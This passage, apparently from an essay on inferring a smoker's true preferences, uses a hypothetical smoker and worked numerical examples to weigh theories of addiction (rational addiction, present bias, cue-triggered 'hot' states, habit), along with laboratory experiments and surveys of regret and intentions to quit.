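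A more informative test is to offer her a block on cigarettes while she still goes to the bar. With these numbers, the block would leave her 2 units worse off if the cue raises the value of smoking, so she would refuse it. If smoking there is a mistake, she would give up as much as 2 units to get the block. The test isn't perfect. In Laibson's model, sensitivity to cues develops with experience, so a rational smoker might accept the block to weaken the bar's effect on her later.

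An analyst could also ask how much she enjoyed the cigarette. If the cue raises its true value, smoking rather than not smoking should improve her evening more at the bar than elsewhere. If it doesn't, she probably overestimated the cigarettes at the bar. The comparison with not smoking matters because relief from discomfort is also a benefit. How much someone wants something can differ from how much they like it, so the analyst can't infer her rating from a strong urge to smoke.

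These measurements are most useful in daily life, where the cues are a person's own. Biernacki and colleagues call craving a well-established predictor of drug use and cite studies in which cocaine and heroin users recorded their surroundings and moods in electronic diaries during the hours before craving and use. Such records show when craving leads to use, but both readings predict that it will. Dana's phone could collect better evidence if it prompted her to rate her craving at random times, recorded where she was, and prompted her for another rating half an hour later, whether or not she had smoked.

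People may also respond to cues differently. *The role of affective learning biases in daily food behaviour* (2026) distinguishes *sign-trackers*, who come to find a cue such as a logo attractive in itself, from *goal-trackers*, who attend to what the cue predicts. If smokers differ in this way, the mistake reading could be right for some and Laibson's reading for others. An average over many smokers would then be a poor guide to Dana.

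### Which state's choices count

Even complete knowledge of how cues affect Dana would not tell an analyst which of her choices to respect. Pennesi models a person as having a cold self with utility $u$ and a hot self with utility $v$. When the intensity of the cue is $\theta$, from 0 (no cue) to 1 (the strongest possible), she chooses according to

$$u_\theta = \big(1-\varphi(\theta)\big)\,u + \varphi(\theta)\,v$$

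where the weight $\varphi(\theta)$ on the hot self rises from 0 to 1 as the cue gets stronger. An analyst who can vary the intensity, for example by making an advertisement larger or brighter, can work out both utilities and the weight.

Suppose a cigarette is worth −2 to Dana's cold self and +6 to her hot self, and each self has a weight of one half when she is at the bar. The combined value is $0.5 \times (-2) + 0.5 \times 6 = +2$, so she smokes. Pennesi allows either the cold self's utility or the combined utility to serve as the standard of welfare. The cigarette harms her by the first standard and benefits her by the second. An advertisement that arouses the hot self is always harmful by the first standard but may not be by the second. Everything she does is consistent with both standards, so choosing between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

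There are good reasons to prefer the calm choice. A calm person can think about more of the consequences, and she has to live with them long after the craving has passed. If Dana's cravings fade as quickly as the snack cravings did, she spends most of the day preferring not to smoke. But the claim that calm people consider everything comes partly from how Bernheim and Rangel's theory defines the cold mode. A real smoker, calm at her desk, may give too little thought to how unpleasant the evening will be without a cigarette.

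The argument for trusting choices made during a craving is that people feel the need only then. A patient who feels fine before an operation might say she won't want painkillers, then ask for them when she wakes up. Few people would hold her to her earlier choice, although she was calmer when she made it. People in both states are prone to what economists call *projection bias*, the mistake of assuming that their future preferences will resemble their present ones. Dana may underestimate at her desk how badly she will want a cigarette at the bar, and once there she may overestimate how long the craving will last.

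This argument is stronger for withdrawal than for a craving that someone else could have prevented. After 12 hours without nicotine, Dana will feel bad whatever her assistant does, and a cigarette or a nicotine patch would bring relief. But if the assistant's reminder at eight in the evening sets off the craving, her wish to smoke is a poor justification for sending the reminder. In the example where the cue makes abstaining worse, she is right to smoke once the craving starts, but she would have been 3 units better off without the reminder.

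## Experiments on habit and compulsion

Dana may also smoke without considering whether the cigarette is worth smoking. If past rewards have made smoking automatic, she could continue after she has stopped valuing it, and for a while her record would look the same as if she still valued it. Psychologists have developed experiments to detect such habits, but they disagree about how much of addiction habit explains.

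### Plans, stored values and habits

An action is *goal-directed* if it depends on what the person knows it will lead to and on how much she wants that outcome now. Computer scientists call this *model-based* control, because the person uses a model of how the world works. If Dana's smoking is goal-directed, it shows that she expects smoking tonight to be worth more than not smoking.

In *model-free* control, the person stores a value for each action, roughly a running average of how good it has been, and picks the action with the highest value without predicting its outcome. This takes little effort, but the stored value changes only when she acts again and experiences the result.

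Suppose a cigarette has been worth 6 units to Dana for years, and not smoking is worth 0. She then starts a medicine that makes cigarettes taste foul, so each one is now worth −4. If her stored value moves a tenth of the way toward the new worth with each cigarette, then after $n$ cigarettes it is

$$V_n = -4 + 10 \times 0.9^n$$

The value falls to 5 after one cigarette and 4.1 after two. After eight it is still 0.3, so she smokes a ninth, which lowers it to −0.1, and she stops. She loses 36 units from the nine cigarettes. A softmax learner deciding whether a cigarette is worth 6 or −4 would multiply the odds in favor of 6 by about 55 for each one she smokes.

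With a better observation model, an analyst could recover her preference from the same record. An analyst who knows when she started the medicine, the old value and the learning rate can work out from the nine cigarettes that the new worth is between about −4.5 and −3.8. This works only because she tastes the difference immediately. If the harm were an illness thirty years away, her stored value would stay at 6 and she would keep smoking.

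In a *stimulus-response habit*, the situation triggers the action directly, without any stored value. If Dana lights up out of habit when she steps onto the balcony, we can infer from her record that smoking there was rewarding in the past, but not how rewarding it was or whether it still is. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) distinguishes such a habit, which weakens once the person experiences a worse outcome, from a *compulsion*, which experience can no longer change. If Dana's smoking were a compulsion in this sense, she would smoke as readily after a hundred foul cigarettes as after nine.

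### The outcome-devaluation test

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard test for habits, which comes from experiments on rats. A researcher trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. The researcher then makes the pellets less attractive while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it sick after it eats them. Finally, the researcher returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses without delivering any pellets, so that the rat can't learn anything new from pressing.

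A rat that now presses less must be taking the pellets' lower value into account, so its pressing is goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, researchers call the pressing a habit. Rats that have had moderate training typically press less, while those that have had extensive training keep pressing.

A rat that keeps pressing could be relying on a stored value or on a stimulus-response habit. Neither changes until pressing leads to the less attractive pellets, which doesn't happen during the test. In both cases, an observer can learn little from the pressing about what the rat wants now.

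### Cocaine users and people with compulsive symptoms

Ersche, Gillan and colleagues (2016), in *Carrots and Sticks Fail to Change Behavior in Cocaine Addiction*, gave a version of the test to 72 people dependent on cocaine, who had used it for an average of 16 years, and 53 people with no history of drug or alcohol abuse. Participants saw pictures of animals and learned which of two buttons to press for each one to win another animal picture, worth points toward a shopping voucher. The researchers then told them that some of the prize pictures had become worthless, showed the original pictures in quick succession, and asked them to press only for prizes that still earned points. Cocaine users pressed significantly more often than the others for worthless prizes, but about equally often for valuable ones.

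The result was different when participants had to avoid electric shocks. They pressed a pedal to prevent a shock to one wrist or the other, and the researchers then disconnected one wrist. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, an annotated edition of the paper, reports that cocaine users avoided fewer of the real shocks than other participants did, but responded to the disconnected wrist much as the others did, even after long training.

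The cocaine users had learned the picture task less well, which could explain their mistakes. When Ersche and colleagues controlled separately for accuracy during training and for knowledge of which button earned which prize, the difference between the groups became weaker but remained significant. The experiment suggests that some cocaine users are prone to habits, but it tested a newly learned button press, so it doesn't show that their cocaine use is a habit.

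Someone may persist with an outdated action because the habit is strong or because their planning is weak. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, used a game that measures planning separately from model-free control. The player first chooses one of two symbols. One leads to a blue screen 70 percent of the time and to an orange screen otherwise, while the other has the reverse odds. On the second screen the player chooses again and may win 25 cents. Suppose she picks the symbol that usually leads to blue, but lands on orange and wins. A planner will switch to the other symbol to return to orange, while a model-free player will pick the same symbol again because she won after choosing it.

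Gillan and colleagues tested 1,413 members of the public online. They combined questionnaire answers into a scale of compulsive behavior and intrusive thought, based mainly on symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), eating disorders and alcohol addiction. People relied 17 percent less on planning for each standard deviation they scored higher on this scale. Anxiety and depression showed no such relationship. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* reports a similar result for 285 patients with OCD, generalized anxiety disorder or both. Higher self-reported compulsivity went with weaker planning, but an OCD diagnosis did not.

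Model-free control was not related to any of the symptoms, which favors weak planning over strong habits as the explanation. However, Gillan and colleagues acknowledge that their model-free measure doesn't seem to detect slow habit learning. The link between planning and symptoms is also loose, since older participants planned less but reported fewer symptoms on every questionnaire. If Dana scored badly on the game, an assistant would still not know which of her cigarettes she had smoked without thinking.

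### Trying to create habits in the laboratory

If repetition creates habits, people should respond less to devaluation after more training. Tricomi and colleagues found this in 2009 with people who pressed keys for snacks. De Wit and colleagues later failed to produce the effect in five experiments with 43 to 74 participants each.

In one experiment, participants pressed pedals to avoid shocks, after either 2 or 33 training trials with each signal. After the researchers disconnected one wrist from the shocks, participants pressed 74 percent less for that wrist and 2 percent less for the other, with no significant difference between the training groups. In a repeat of the snack experiment, participants pressed about 1,900 times during one day of training or about 8,600 times over three days. After eating their fill of one snack, both groups pressed less for it. Three days is short compared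 with years of smoking, though, so these failures to produce habits don't show that long-standing habits are rare.

Later researchers also found no effect of training, but some concluded instead that the task creates habits almost immediately, because many of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack after a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food, so that the devalued outcome meant losing money. Extra training still had no effect, and most participants adjusted their behavior. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the devaluation instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalyzed data from two of the earlier studies and again found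 that habit-like behavior depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* discusses an experiment in which smokers who had just had a cigarette still worked for tobacco at a rate above 40 percent. They may have been thinking ahead, since regular smokers know they will soon want another. An analyst who took this behavior for a habit could wrongly override something the smokers wanted.

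Another standard test changes the link between the action and the reward instead of the reward's value. In *Reduced Glutamate Turnover in the Putamen Is Linked With Automatic Habits*, which concerns cocaine addiction, pressing a button earned a 20-pence coin 60 percent of the time. Later, coins arrived just as often without a press, so participants no longer had a reason to press. But Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this kind of test has the same difficulty detecting habits created by training.

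Habits are easier to detect when people have to hurry. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same participants responded habitually under time pressure but followed their goals when they had longer to prepare. Similarly, Dana could light a cigarette before thinking about it, but put the pack away if something made her pause.

### Distress and deliberate drug use

Hogarth argues that addiction is mainly goal-directed. On this account, people who become addicted value the drug highly, and distress raises that value until it outweighs their wish to abstain.

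Part of the case is that evidence for habits in addiction is weak. Hogarth reviews 11 devaluation tests involving drug users. Eight found no greater tendency toward habit in users or in more dependent users. Ersche and colleagues' shock task is one of those eight, and their picture task is one of the three that did find a greater tendency. In all three, the people who seemed habitual had also learned the rules of the task less well, so Hogarth suspects that they were not fully engaged. Ersche and colleagues' controls partly answer this objection, but they adjusted for only one measure of learning at a time. Hogarth's count also gives small and large studies equal weight.

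*Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* examines choices between drugs and other rewards. Making the drug less attractive reduced how often people chose it, and the effect was just as strong in more dependent users in all four studies that checked.

Animal experiments on habit have had mixed results. According to Hogarth, rats often seek drugs habitually when they have one lever, but usually stay goal-directed when they can choose between two levers with different rewards, a situation closer to human life. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats still responded to devaluation of alcohol after at least 100 training sessions. But in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats behaved habitually even with a choice of two levers: they preferred saccharin to cocaine, and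 continued to prefer it after the researchers had devalued it.

Some rats keep taking a drug even when it comes with an electric shock, which looks like compulsion. In 11 of the 15 animal studies that Hogarth reviews, this persistence went together with a higher value for the drug on a separate measure. The rats may have disliked the shock but wanted the drug enough to accept it. However, *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* links this persistence to habits that don't adapt.

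Hogarth's positive evidence comes partly from experiments on mood. In one, smokers chose between earning tobacco and earning food, then smoked as much as they wanted. After a procedure that improved their mood, they chose tobacco less often than before. After a procedure designed to worsen mood, the smokers whose mood did get worse chose tobacco more often, even though they had just smoked. That result is less secure than it looks, because it concerns only the smokers whose mood got worse, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. In another experiment, negative statements made people who drink to cope with bad feelings choose alcohol more often.

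Suppose a cigarette is worth −4 to Dana on a calm evening. When she is distressed, it also gives her 8 units of relief, so it is worth +4, and an assistant that took it away would leave her worse off that night. Relieving her distress in some other way would remove her reason to smoke. But a goal-directed choice depends on the value she expects, which could be wrong. If she expects 8 units of relief and gets only 3, she will choose a cigarette that is worth −1.

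Hogarth's conclusion also does not settle most of the dispute between economists. A rational addict, a present-biased smoker and a smoker with temptation preferences all take the outcome into account, so all should pass a devaluation test. Only the hot mode, in its strict form, predicts that a smoker will fail it.

A deliberate smoker can also appear to be stuck in a habit. Ainslie (2017), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit*, points out that people easily interrupt ordinary routines, for example to stop at a grocery store on the way to work. He thinks that bad habits persist because people treat each choice as a test of what they will do in future. In the earlier example, the present-biased Dana valued tonight's cigarette at +1 and a cigarette on each of the next six evenings at −2. If she believes that smoking tonight means smoking all week, she values smoking tonight at $1 - 12 = -11$,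 so she abstains. After many failed attempts, she may stop believing that abstaining tonight affects the rest of the week. She then values smoking tonight at +1, so she smokes, although she still wants to quit.

### Drugs or money

In laboratory experiments by the neuroscientist Carl Hart, regular users of crack cocaine chose between a dose and a small amount of money or a voucher, and they often turned down the dose. Hogarth cites several other experiments in which people chose drugs less often when the alternative was larger, or when they had to wait or work harder for the drug. These results would not be expected if drug use were an irresistible compulsion.

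*Contingency management* applies this in treatment by rewarding patients for staying off a drug, usually confirmed by a urine test. The rewards that Halpern and colleagues offered smokers worked the same way. Most of those smokers still didn't quit, but that doesn't prove they smoked compulsively, since they may have valued avoiding the discomfort of quitting more than the money.

People's response to incentives doesn't show that they endorse their drug use when nobody is paying them. Tonight's cigarette is worth +1 to the present-biased Dana, so she will give it up for an immediate payment worth 2 units, but will refuse a payment worth half a unit and smoke. We can infer from these choices what the cigarette is worth to her at that moment, but its long-run value is still −4.

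An offer of money may also change how she chooses. Being on the balcony might trigger her usual cigarette without thought, whereas a stranger holding out a banknote makes her stop and compare. Her answer would then show that she can override the habit, but not whether she had weighed up each of the hundreds of cigarettes she smoked before the offer.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that addiction increases how much people want a drug without increasing how much they like it. In their *incentive-sensitization* theory, dopamine systems in the brain give rewards and their cues *incentive salience*, a pull that attracts attention and motivates effort. Repeated drug use makes these systems more reactive, which strengthens the pull. Liking, the pleasure of taking the drug, depends on partly separate systems and can stay the same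 or fade. Berridge and his colleagues supported this distinction by showing that boosting dopamine in rats made them work harder for sugar but did not increase their facial reactions to pleasant tastes.

Suppose a cigarette gives Dana 6 units of pleasure and later does her 10 units of harm, but years of smoking have raised her wanting to 12. She acts as though the cigarette had a net value of +2, when its net value is −4. An analyst who assumed that wanting matches pleasure would infer that she gets at least 10 units of pleasure from it. Her wanting need not fall each time a cigarette disappoints her, unlike the stored value in the example of the foul cigarettes. She might also walk across town in the rain to get one, which doesn't look like an automatic habit.

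The theory fits Biernacki and colleagues' suggestion that craving can separate what patients will pay for from what they find desirable. Hogarth is more skeptical of explanations based on cues, because people with more severe dependence do not reliably react more strongly to drug cues. An analyst could ask Dana how much she wants a cigarette before she smokes it and how much she enjoyed it afterwards. A large gap between her answers would be a reason to distrust her purchase record. It would not settle what she values, because people also value things for reasons other than pleasure. For example, a runner may want to finish a marathon while hating the last ten miles.

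## Surveys of regret and intentions to quit

An assistant could also ask Dana whether she regrets smoking. Most smokers say they regret having started, but that doesn't necessarily mean they smoke against their own interests. Someone can regret a gamble that was sensible when she took it, and regretting having started doesn't imply that stopping now would be better.

### What smokers say about starting

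Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, analyzed a 2014 web survey in which 1,331 American smokers answered the question, "If you had it to do over again, would you start smoking cigarettes?" Of these smokers, 71.5 percent said no, which the researchers counted as regret. Another 7.8 percent said yes, and 20.7 percent said they didn't know.

Earlier surveys found even more regret. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues asked smokers in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States whether they agreed that they would not have started smoking if they could choose again. Between 89.2 and 91.3 percent agreed, according to the ITC Project's *Scientific Journal Articles*, a list of publications from its international tobacco surveys.

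How the question was asked may explain part of the difference. Fong and colleagues interviewed people by telephone and asked them to rate their agreement with a statement of regret on a five-point scale. Nayak and colleagues' survey offered "don't know" as an answer. Among those who gave another answer, 90 percent regretted starting, about the same as in the telephone surveys. But excluding the "don't know" group may overstate regret, because they were about as likely to have tried to quit in the past year as smokers without regret (21 and 24 percent), and much less likely than those with regret (45 percent).

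*Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2020 web survey of 3,778 smokers, about half of whom also vaped or used heated tobacco. The survey used nearly the same statement as Fong and colleagues, and 67.7 percent agreed with it, 20.3 percent were neutral and 12.0 percent disagreed. Yet only 28.5 percent said that smoking had lowered their quality of life by "a fair amount" or more. Many Korean smokers therefore seem to regret starting without thinking that smoking has done much damage to their lives so far. They may be worried about later harm, since 92.2 percent were at least a little worried about their future health.

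Regret was also linked to worry in the United States, where Nayak and colleagues found that 48 percent of regretful smokers thought a lot about the health effects of smoking, compared with 15 percent of those without regret. They conclude that smokers get little benefit from smoking, and that regulators should include regret in cost-benefit analyses. The first conclusion goes beyond their data, because asking smokers whether they would start again doesn't measure how much they enjoy smoking now.

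### Wanting to quit, trying and succeeding

In 2022, 67.7 percent of American smokers wanted to quit, as VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues report in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the past year, 53.3 percent had tried to quit, but only 8.8 percent had quit and stayed off cigarettes for at least six months.

More recent figures are slightly better. In *Increase successful quit attempts in adults who smoke*, the federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) puts the success rate at 11.4 percent for 2024. This figure is adjusted for age, so it is comparable to ODPHP's adjusted rate of 9.6 percent for 2022, not to the 8.8 percent.

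The gap between trying to quit and succeeding is partly due to how each is defined. ODPHP counts a smoker as having tried if she stopped for one day or longer because she was trying to quit. This includes someone who stopped four months ago and hasn't relapsed, although it is too early to count her as a success.

Even with these qualifications, many people try to quit and then smoke again. A present-biased smoker would do this, and so would one who encounters too many cues to smoke. A rational addict might too, if she had to try quitting to learn how unpleasant it was.

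### A rational start that ends in regret

Becker and Murphy's original theory assumes that people know how a drug will affect them. In *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, Orphanides and Zervos (1995) instead assume that an addictive good harms some people more than others, that each person starts out with beliefs but no certainty about how badly it will affect her, and that, as she uses the good, she updates those beliefs as well as the evidence allows. Each choice she makes is the best one given what she knows, and she never reverses a plan without new information. She can still end up addicted, regretting both her past use and her first estimate of the danger.

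Suppose that one starter in five is susceptible. Over a lifetime, smoking costs a susceptible person 30 units and gives anyone else a gain of 8. For someone who doesn't know which type she is, starting is worth

$$0.8 \times 8 - 0.2 \times 30 = +0.4$$

so she starts. Suppose also that each month of smoking has a one in ten chance of revealing the harm to a susceptible smoker, for example through a bad cough or a failed attempt to cut down, and never gives anyone else a false alarm. After a year without trouble, her estimate of the risk falls from 20 percent to

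$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9^{12}}{0.2 \times 0.9^{12} + 0.8} \approx 0.07$$

About 28 percent of susceptible smokers will get through the first year this way. They have good reason to grow more confident, but meanwhile their consumption stock builds up. By the time they learn how harmful the habit is for them, quitting may already do them more harm than good. As Bose and Makris (2010) explain in *Compulsive and Addictive Consumption*, someone who has learned this is in the same position as Becker and Murphy's addict, who wishes she had never started but is right to continue.

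If Dana is such a smoker, her regret is sincere but gives her assistant no reason to take tonight's cigarette away. An easier way to quit would help her. A warning would have helped before she started, but she would learn nothing from one now.

Starting to smoke is optimal only relative to the smoker's beliefs. With these payoffs, smoking looks worthwhile to anyone who puts her own risk below about 21 percent. If a woman believes her risk is 5 percent, she values starting at $0.95 \times 8 - 0.05 \times 30 = +6.1$, but if her true risk is 50 percent, starting is actually worth −11. Orphanides and Zervos conclude that harmful addiction is most likely to draw in people who are prone to it and believe that "it could not happen to them". Their theory classes her choice as rational, but most people would say she was mistaken about the facts.

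Smokers can be overconfident even if people in general are not. Suppose everyone's risk is 25 percent, which is too high for starting to be worthwhile. Half guess 15 percent and half guess 35 percent, so the average guess is correct. Only those who guess 15 percent will start, so every smoker has underestimated the risk. Scientific American's *Dangerous Optimism* reports a difference of this kind among 12- to 17-year-olds. Sixty percent of smokers agreed that they could smoke for a few years and then quit if they wanted to, compared with 26 percent of nonsmokers. The smokers may have started because they were confident, or may have adopted the belief afterwards to justify smoking.

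Researchers disagree about whether people underestimate the harm. Regulation's *New Cigarette Paternalism* (2002) argues that the public overestimates it. Men put the average loss of life from smoking at 10.1 years and women at 14.8, while scientific estimates were six to eight. However, Nayak and colleagues cite a loss of more than ten years for long-term smokers, and by that standard the men were about right. The theory also depends on what a person believes about the harm to herself, which may differ from what she believes about the average smoker.

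A more basic difficulty is that many smokers don't remember weighing the decision at all. In Nayak and colleagues' survey, 81 percent of regretful smokers said they smoked their first cigarette without much thought, as did 68 percent of those without regret. More than half of all respondents hadn't thought about how long they would go on smoking. These are memories from years earlier, and people who regret a decision may prefer to remember it as thoughtless. Still, they give little support to the idea that teenagers calculate the odds before they start smoking, though a theory that assumes this can predict choices well without describing what people actually thought.

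### Who is left to answer the survey

Surveys of current smokers leave out everyone who has quit. Take 100 people who start on the terms above. Twenty turn out to be susceptible and 80 don't. If 90 percent of the lucky ones later quit, 8 of them still smoke. The susceptible find quitting much harder, so suppose that only 20 percent of them manage it, which leaves 16. The share of remaining smokers who regret starting is

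$$\frac{16}{16 + 8} = \frac{2}{3}$$

even though only a fifth of the starters were unlucky, and all 100 made a reasonable bet. A high rate of regret among current smokers is therefore compatible with rational starting.

In this example 76 percent of starters quit, but the real share is somewhat lower. The CDC reports that 66.5 percent of American adults who had ever smoked had quit by 2021, and the US Tobacco Atlas' *Smoking Cessation* gives 65 percent for 2024. If 35 percent still smoke and 71.5 percent of them regret starting, about 25 percent of everyone who has ever smoked still smokes and regrets starting. If only the unlucky regret it, at least a quarter of starters would have to be unlucky. With a loss of 30, starting would then have been a good bet only if the other three quarters gained more than 10 units each, instead of 8.

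That estimate is rough, because it combines surveys from different years. It doesn't count people who stopped before their hundredth cigarette as having smoked, which makes starting look more dangerous. It also leaves out smokers who have died, which makes starting look safer.

Present bias could produce the same selection, so selection is not evidence for the learning theory. If people who start smoking differ in how present-biased they are, those with little present bias would find it easier to quit, and the remaining smokers would again be unusually regretful. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know what else smokers regret and whether they can predict their own behavior.

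### Regret over last night's cigarette

The surveys ask about starting to smoke, which Dana did years ago. Under the learning theory, she can regret that decision. But the theory also implies that once she knows she is susceptible, each further cigarette is her best available choice, so she has no reason to regret the one she smoked last night.

The question needs careful wording because, the morning after smoking, the pleasure is over and the harm is still to come. Even a contented rational addict might then wish she had abstained. A better question is whether the cigarette was worth it, counting the pleasure she had. With the numbers used earlier, a rational addict who got 12 units of pleasure for 10 units of harm would say yes. A present-biased smoker who got 6 units for the same harm would say no, as would someone who had smoked in hot mode. A smoker with temptation preferences would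 give a mixed answer, because smoking was better than resisting once the pack was in front of her, but she would have preferred not to have the pack.

Dana might also learn something from a single cigarette, such as that it gives her a headache, and regret it for that reason. What she can't do, on the learning theory, is expect to regret it. A person who updates her beliefs correctly can't predict which way they will move. In the example, a new smoker thinks there is a 2 percent chance that this month will reveal the harm, which would raise her estimated risk from 20 percent to 100. Otherwise her estimate falls to about 18.4 percent. The average is where she started:

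$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.184 = 0.20$$

A smoker who already expects next month's evidence to turn her against smoking should be against it now. So if she regrets the same kind of cigarette every morning for a year without learning anything new, that is strong evidence against the learning theory. Her regret fits present bias and cue-triggered smoking much better.

Repeated failures to quit are harder to interpret. In Bose and Makris's theory, a smoker knows that smoking harms her health but doesn't know whether it makes her future cravings more likely. They give the example of an academic who smokes to concentrate before a deadline. The cigarette may help, but her past smoking may have created the need for it. She can test this by stopping for a while to see whether the need fades, so on this account a failed attempt to quit can be a reasonable experiment.

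But a smoker who experiments should eventually reach a conclusion. Suppose Dana thinks there is an even chance that her cravings can fade if she stops smoking. An attempt causes her 20 units of discomfort, and being free of the cravings would be worth 150. If they can fade, each attempt has a one in two chance of success. Her first attempt has an expected benefit of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 150 = 37.5$, which outweighs the discomfort. After one failure, she puts the chance that her cravings can fade at one third, and the expected benefit of another attempt is still 25. After two failures, the chance is one fifth and the expected benefit is only 15, so she stops trying to quit. A twentieth attempt would be hard to explain in this way unless something had changed, such as a new medicine or a less stressful job.

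### Can smokers predict when they will quit?

Jarvis, McIntyre and Bates (2002), in *Effectiveness of smoking cessation initiatives*, surveyed 893 British smokers. As in the other surveys, most (83 percent) said they would not start if they had their time again. They also overestimated their chances of stopping. More than half expected to stop within two years, according to Innovations Report's *Smokers disillusioned and over-optimistic about quitting*, whereas about 6 percent do.

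The true figure may be higher than 6 percent today, but the smokers would still have been too optimistic. At the latest American rate of 11.4 percent a year, about a fifth would have quit within two years.

The learning theory allows for some people quitting sooner than they expected and others later. But if their beliefs are right on average when they start, these errors should cancel out across a large group. When more than half expect something that happens to at most a fifth, many of them must have started with overly optimistic beliefs or be learning less from experience than they should.

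Forecasts should also improve with experience. The adult smokers in the Scientific American article were 12 percentage points less likely than the adolescents to agree that they could smoke for a few years and then quit, which suggests that people do learn. But this compares different people, and the most confident adolescents may have quit before adulthood. A better test would follow the same smokers through several attempts to quit. *Estimating Biased Beliefs in Smoking Cessation*, a 2018 conference paper, describes a randomized field experiment with a similar purpose. The researchers offered 397 participants varying incentives to abstain over 12 weeks to study what smokers believe about their future willingness to abstain, and how a period of abstinence affects that willingness.

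An assistant could keep a record of this kind for one person. Suppose Dana says ten times that she has a 70 percent chance of getting through the coming week without a cigarette. If her forecasts are accurate, she should fail about three times. If the weeks are also independent, the chance that she fails all ten times is about six in a million. If she lowers her forecast to 40 percent and then to 10 as the failures accumulate, she is learning about herself, but if she keeps saying 70, she looks naive in the sense that O'Donoghue and Rabin describe.

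Accurate forecasts would not show that a smoker is a rational addict, because a sophisticated present-biased smoker also predicts her lapses correctly. So do the smokers in Bernheim and Rangel's model, who know that cues will sometimes make them smoke against their better judgment. The table combines both tests.

| Theory | Was last night's cigarette worth it? | Forecasts of quitting |
|---|---|---|
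| Learning, once she knows her type | Yes | Right on average if early beliefs were |
| Naive present bias | No | Too optimistic, even after failures |
| Sophisticated present bias | No | Accurate |
| Temptation preferences | Yes, but she wishes the pack had not been there | Accurate |
| Hot mode | No | Accurate |

### How far to trust the answers

Smokers lose nothing by telling a researcher they want to quit when they don't mean it. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*. Smokers also have a motive to say it, because people tend to give answers that make a good impression. VanFrank and colleagues list this tendency, called *social desirability bias*, among the limitations of their survey.

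Suppose that everyone who wants to quit says so, and that 40 percent of the others say so too. If $w$ is the share who really want to quit, the official figure of 67.7 percent implies

$$w + 0.4\,(1 - w) = 0.677$$

which gives $w = 0.46$. A survey in which two thirds want to quit is then consistent with fewer than half actually wanting to. On the same assumption, Dana's statement multiplies the odds that she wants to quit by 2.5, slightly less than the factor of 2.7 by which a softmax learner moves the odds the other way after one evening of smoking. Repeating it to her doctor and her sister adds less than we might think, since the wish to please could explain all three statements.

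Surveys can also understate regret. Nayak and colleagues describe research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which smokers can relieve by telling themselves that smoking reduces stress or that nonsmokers get lung cancer too. Some smokers who say they would start again may be justifying a habit they can't break.

According to Han and colleagues, earlier studies found more regret in countries with stricter tobacco policies and stronger disapproval of smoking. Disapproval may change what smokers say, but these conditions also make smoking more unpleasant, so smokers may have more to regret. Within Korea, social disapproval was not a statistically significant predictor of plans to quit after adjusting for health beliefs and other factors. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a doubling of the odds, so this is only weak evidence against an effect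 of social pressure.

Quit attempts give some evidence that stated regret is sincere. Regretful smokers were nearly twice as likely as those without regret to have tried to quit in the past year. Yet 55 percent of them had made no attempt, perhaps because they lacked confidence rather than desire. In *Trying to Stop Smoking*, Eiser, van der Pligt and colleagues surveyed smokers who had contacted a television company for help with quitting. Their intention to try depended on how confident they were of succeeding, as well as on the health benefits they expected. Doubts about succeeding were reasonable, since only 164 of the 1,848 who answered again a year later had become abstinent. An assistant that assumed people without a plan to quit were happy to smoke would risk wrongful endorsement.

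An intention to quit is least informative when it has no date, because no amount of smoking contradicts it. In Korea, 66.4 percent of smokers planned to quit, but only 6.5 percent planned to do so within a month, and 30.9 percent in more than six months. In the United States, 42.6 percent of Nayak and colleagues' respondents planned to quit "someday". Such a plan could come from a rational addict who is waiting, as Becker and Murphy suggest, until quitting is worth the hardship, or from someone who says yes to the survey question because it is easier than saying no.

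A date makes the plan testable. Suppose quitting brings Dana 10 units of disutility in the month she does it and 15 units of benefit afterwards. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, quitting this month is worth $-10 + 0.5 \times 15 = -2.5$ to her, while quitting next month is worth $0.5 \times (-10 + 15) = +2.5$. If she is naive, she will plan to quit next month, then postpone again when next month comes. A rational smoker facing the same trade-off would quit at once. She might have a good reason to wait for a particular date, such as the end of a stressful project, but she should not need a new reason every month. The assistant would therefore learn much more from twelve broken quit dates than from twelve statements that she wants to quit.

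## Well-being data and the unhappy but rational addict

Critics of rational addiction object that it implies addicts are happy, when many are discontented and depressed. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy. A divorce or the loss of a job can lower someone's utility while raising the benefit of a cigarette or a drink. Such a person is unhappy while using the drug, but would be "even more unhappy" without it.

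If this is right, Dana's low mood doesn't show that she smokes against her own preferences. Her assistant would also need to know how she would feel if she smoked less.

### Harm, unhappiness and irrationality

Dana can be unhappy, and smoking can have harmed her, without smoking going against her own utility. Suppose her well-being is 3 out of 10 while she smokes and would be 2 if she stopped. A similar woman who never smoked or divorced is at 7. Dana is unhappy, and years of smoking may well have lowered her well-being whether or not she smokes tonight. But her choice now is between 3 and 2, so smoking is the better option.

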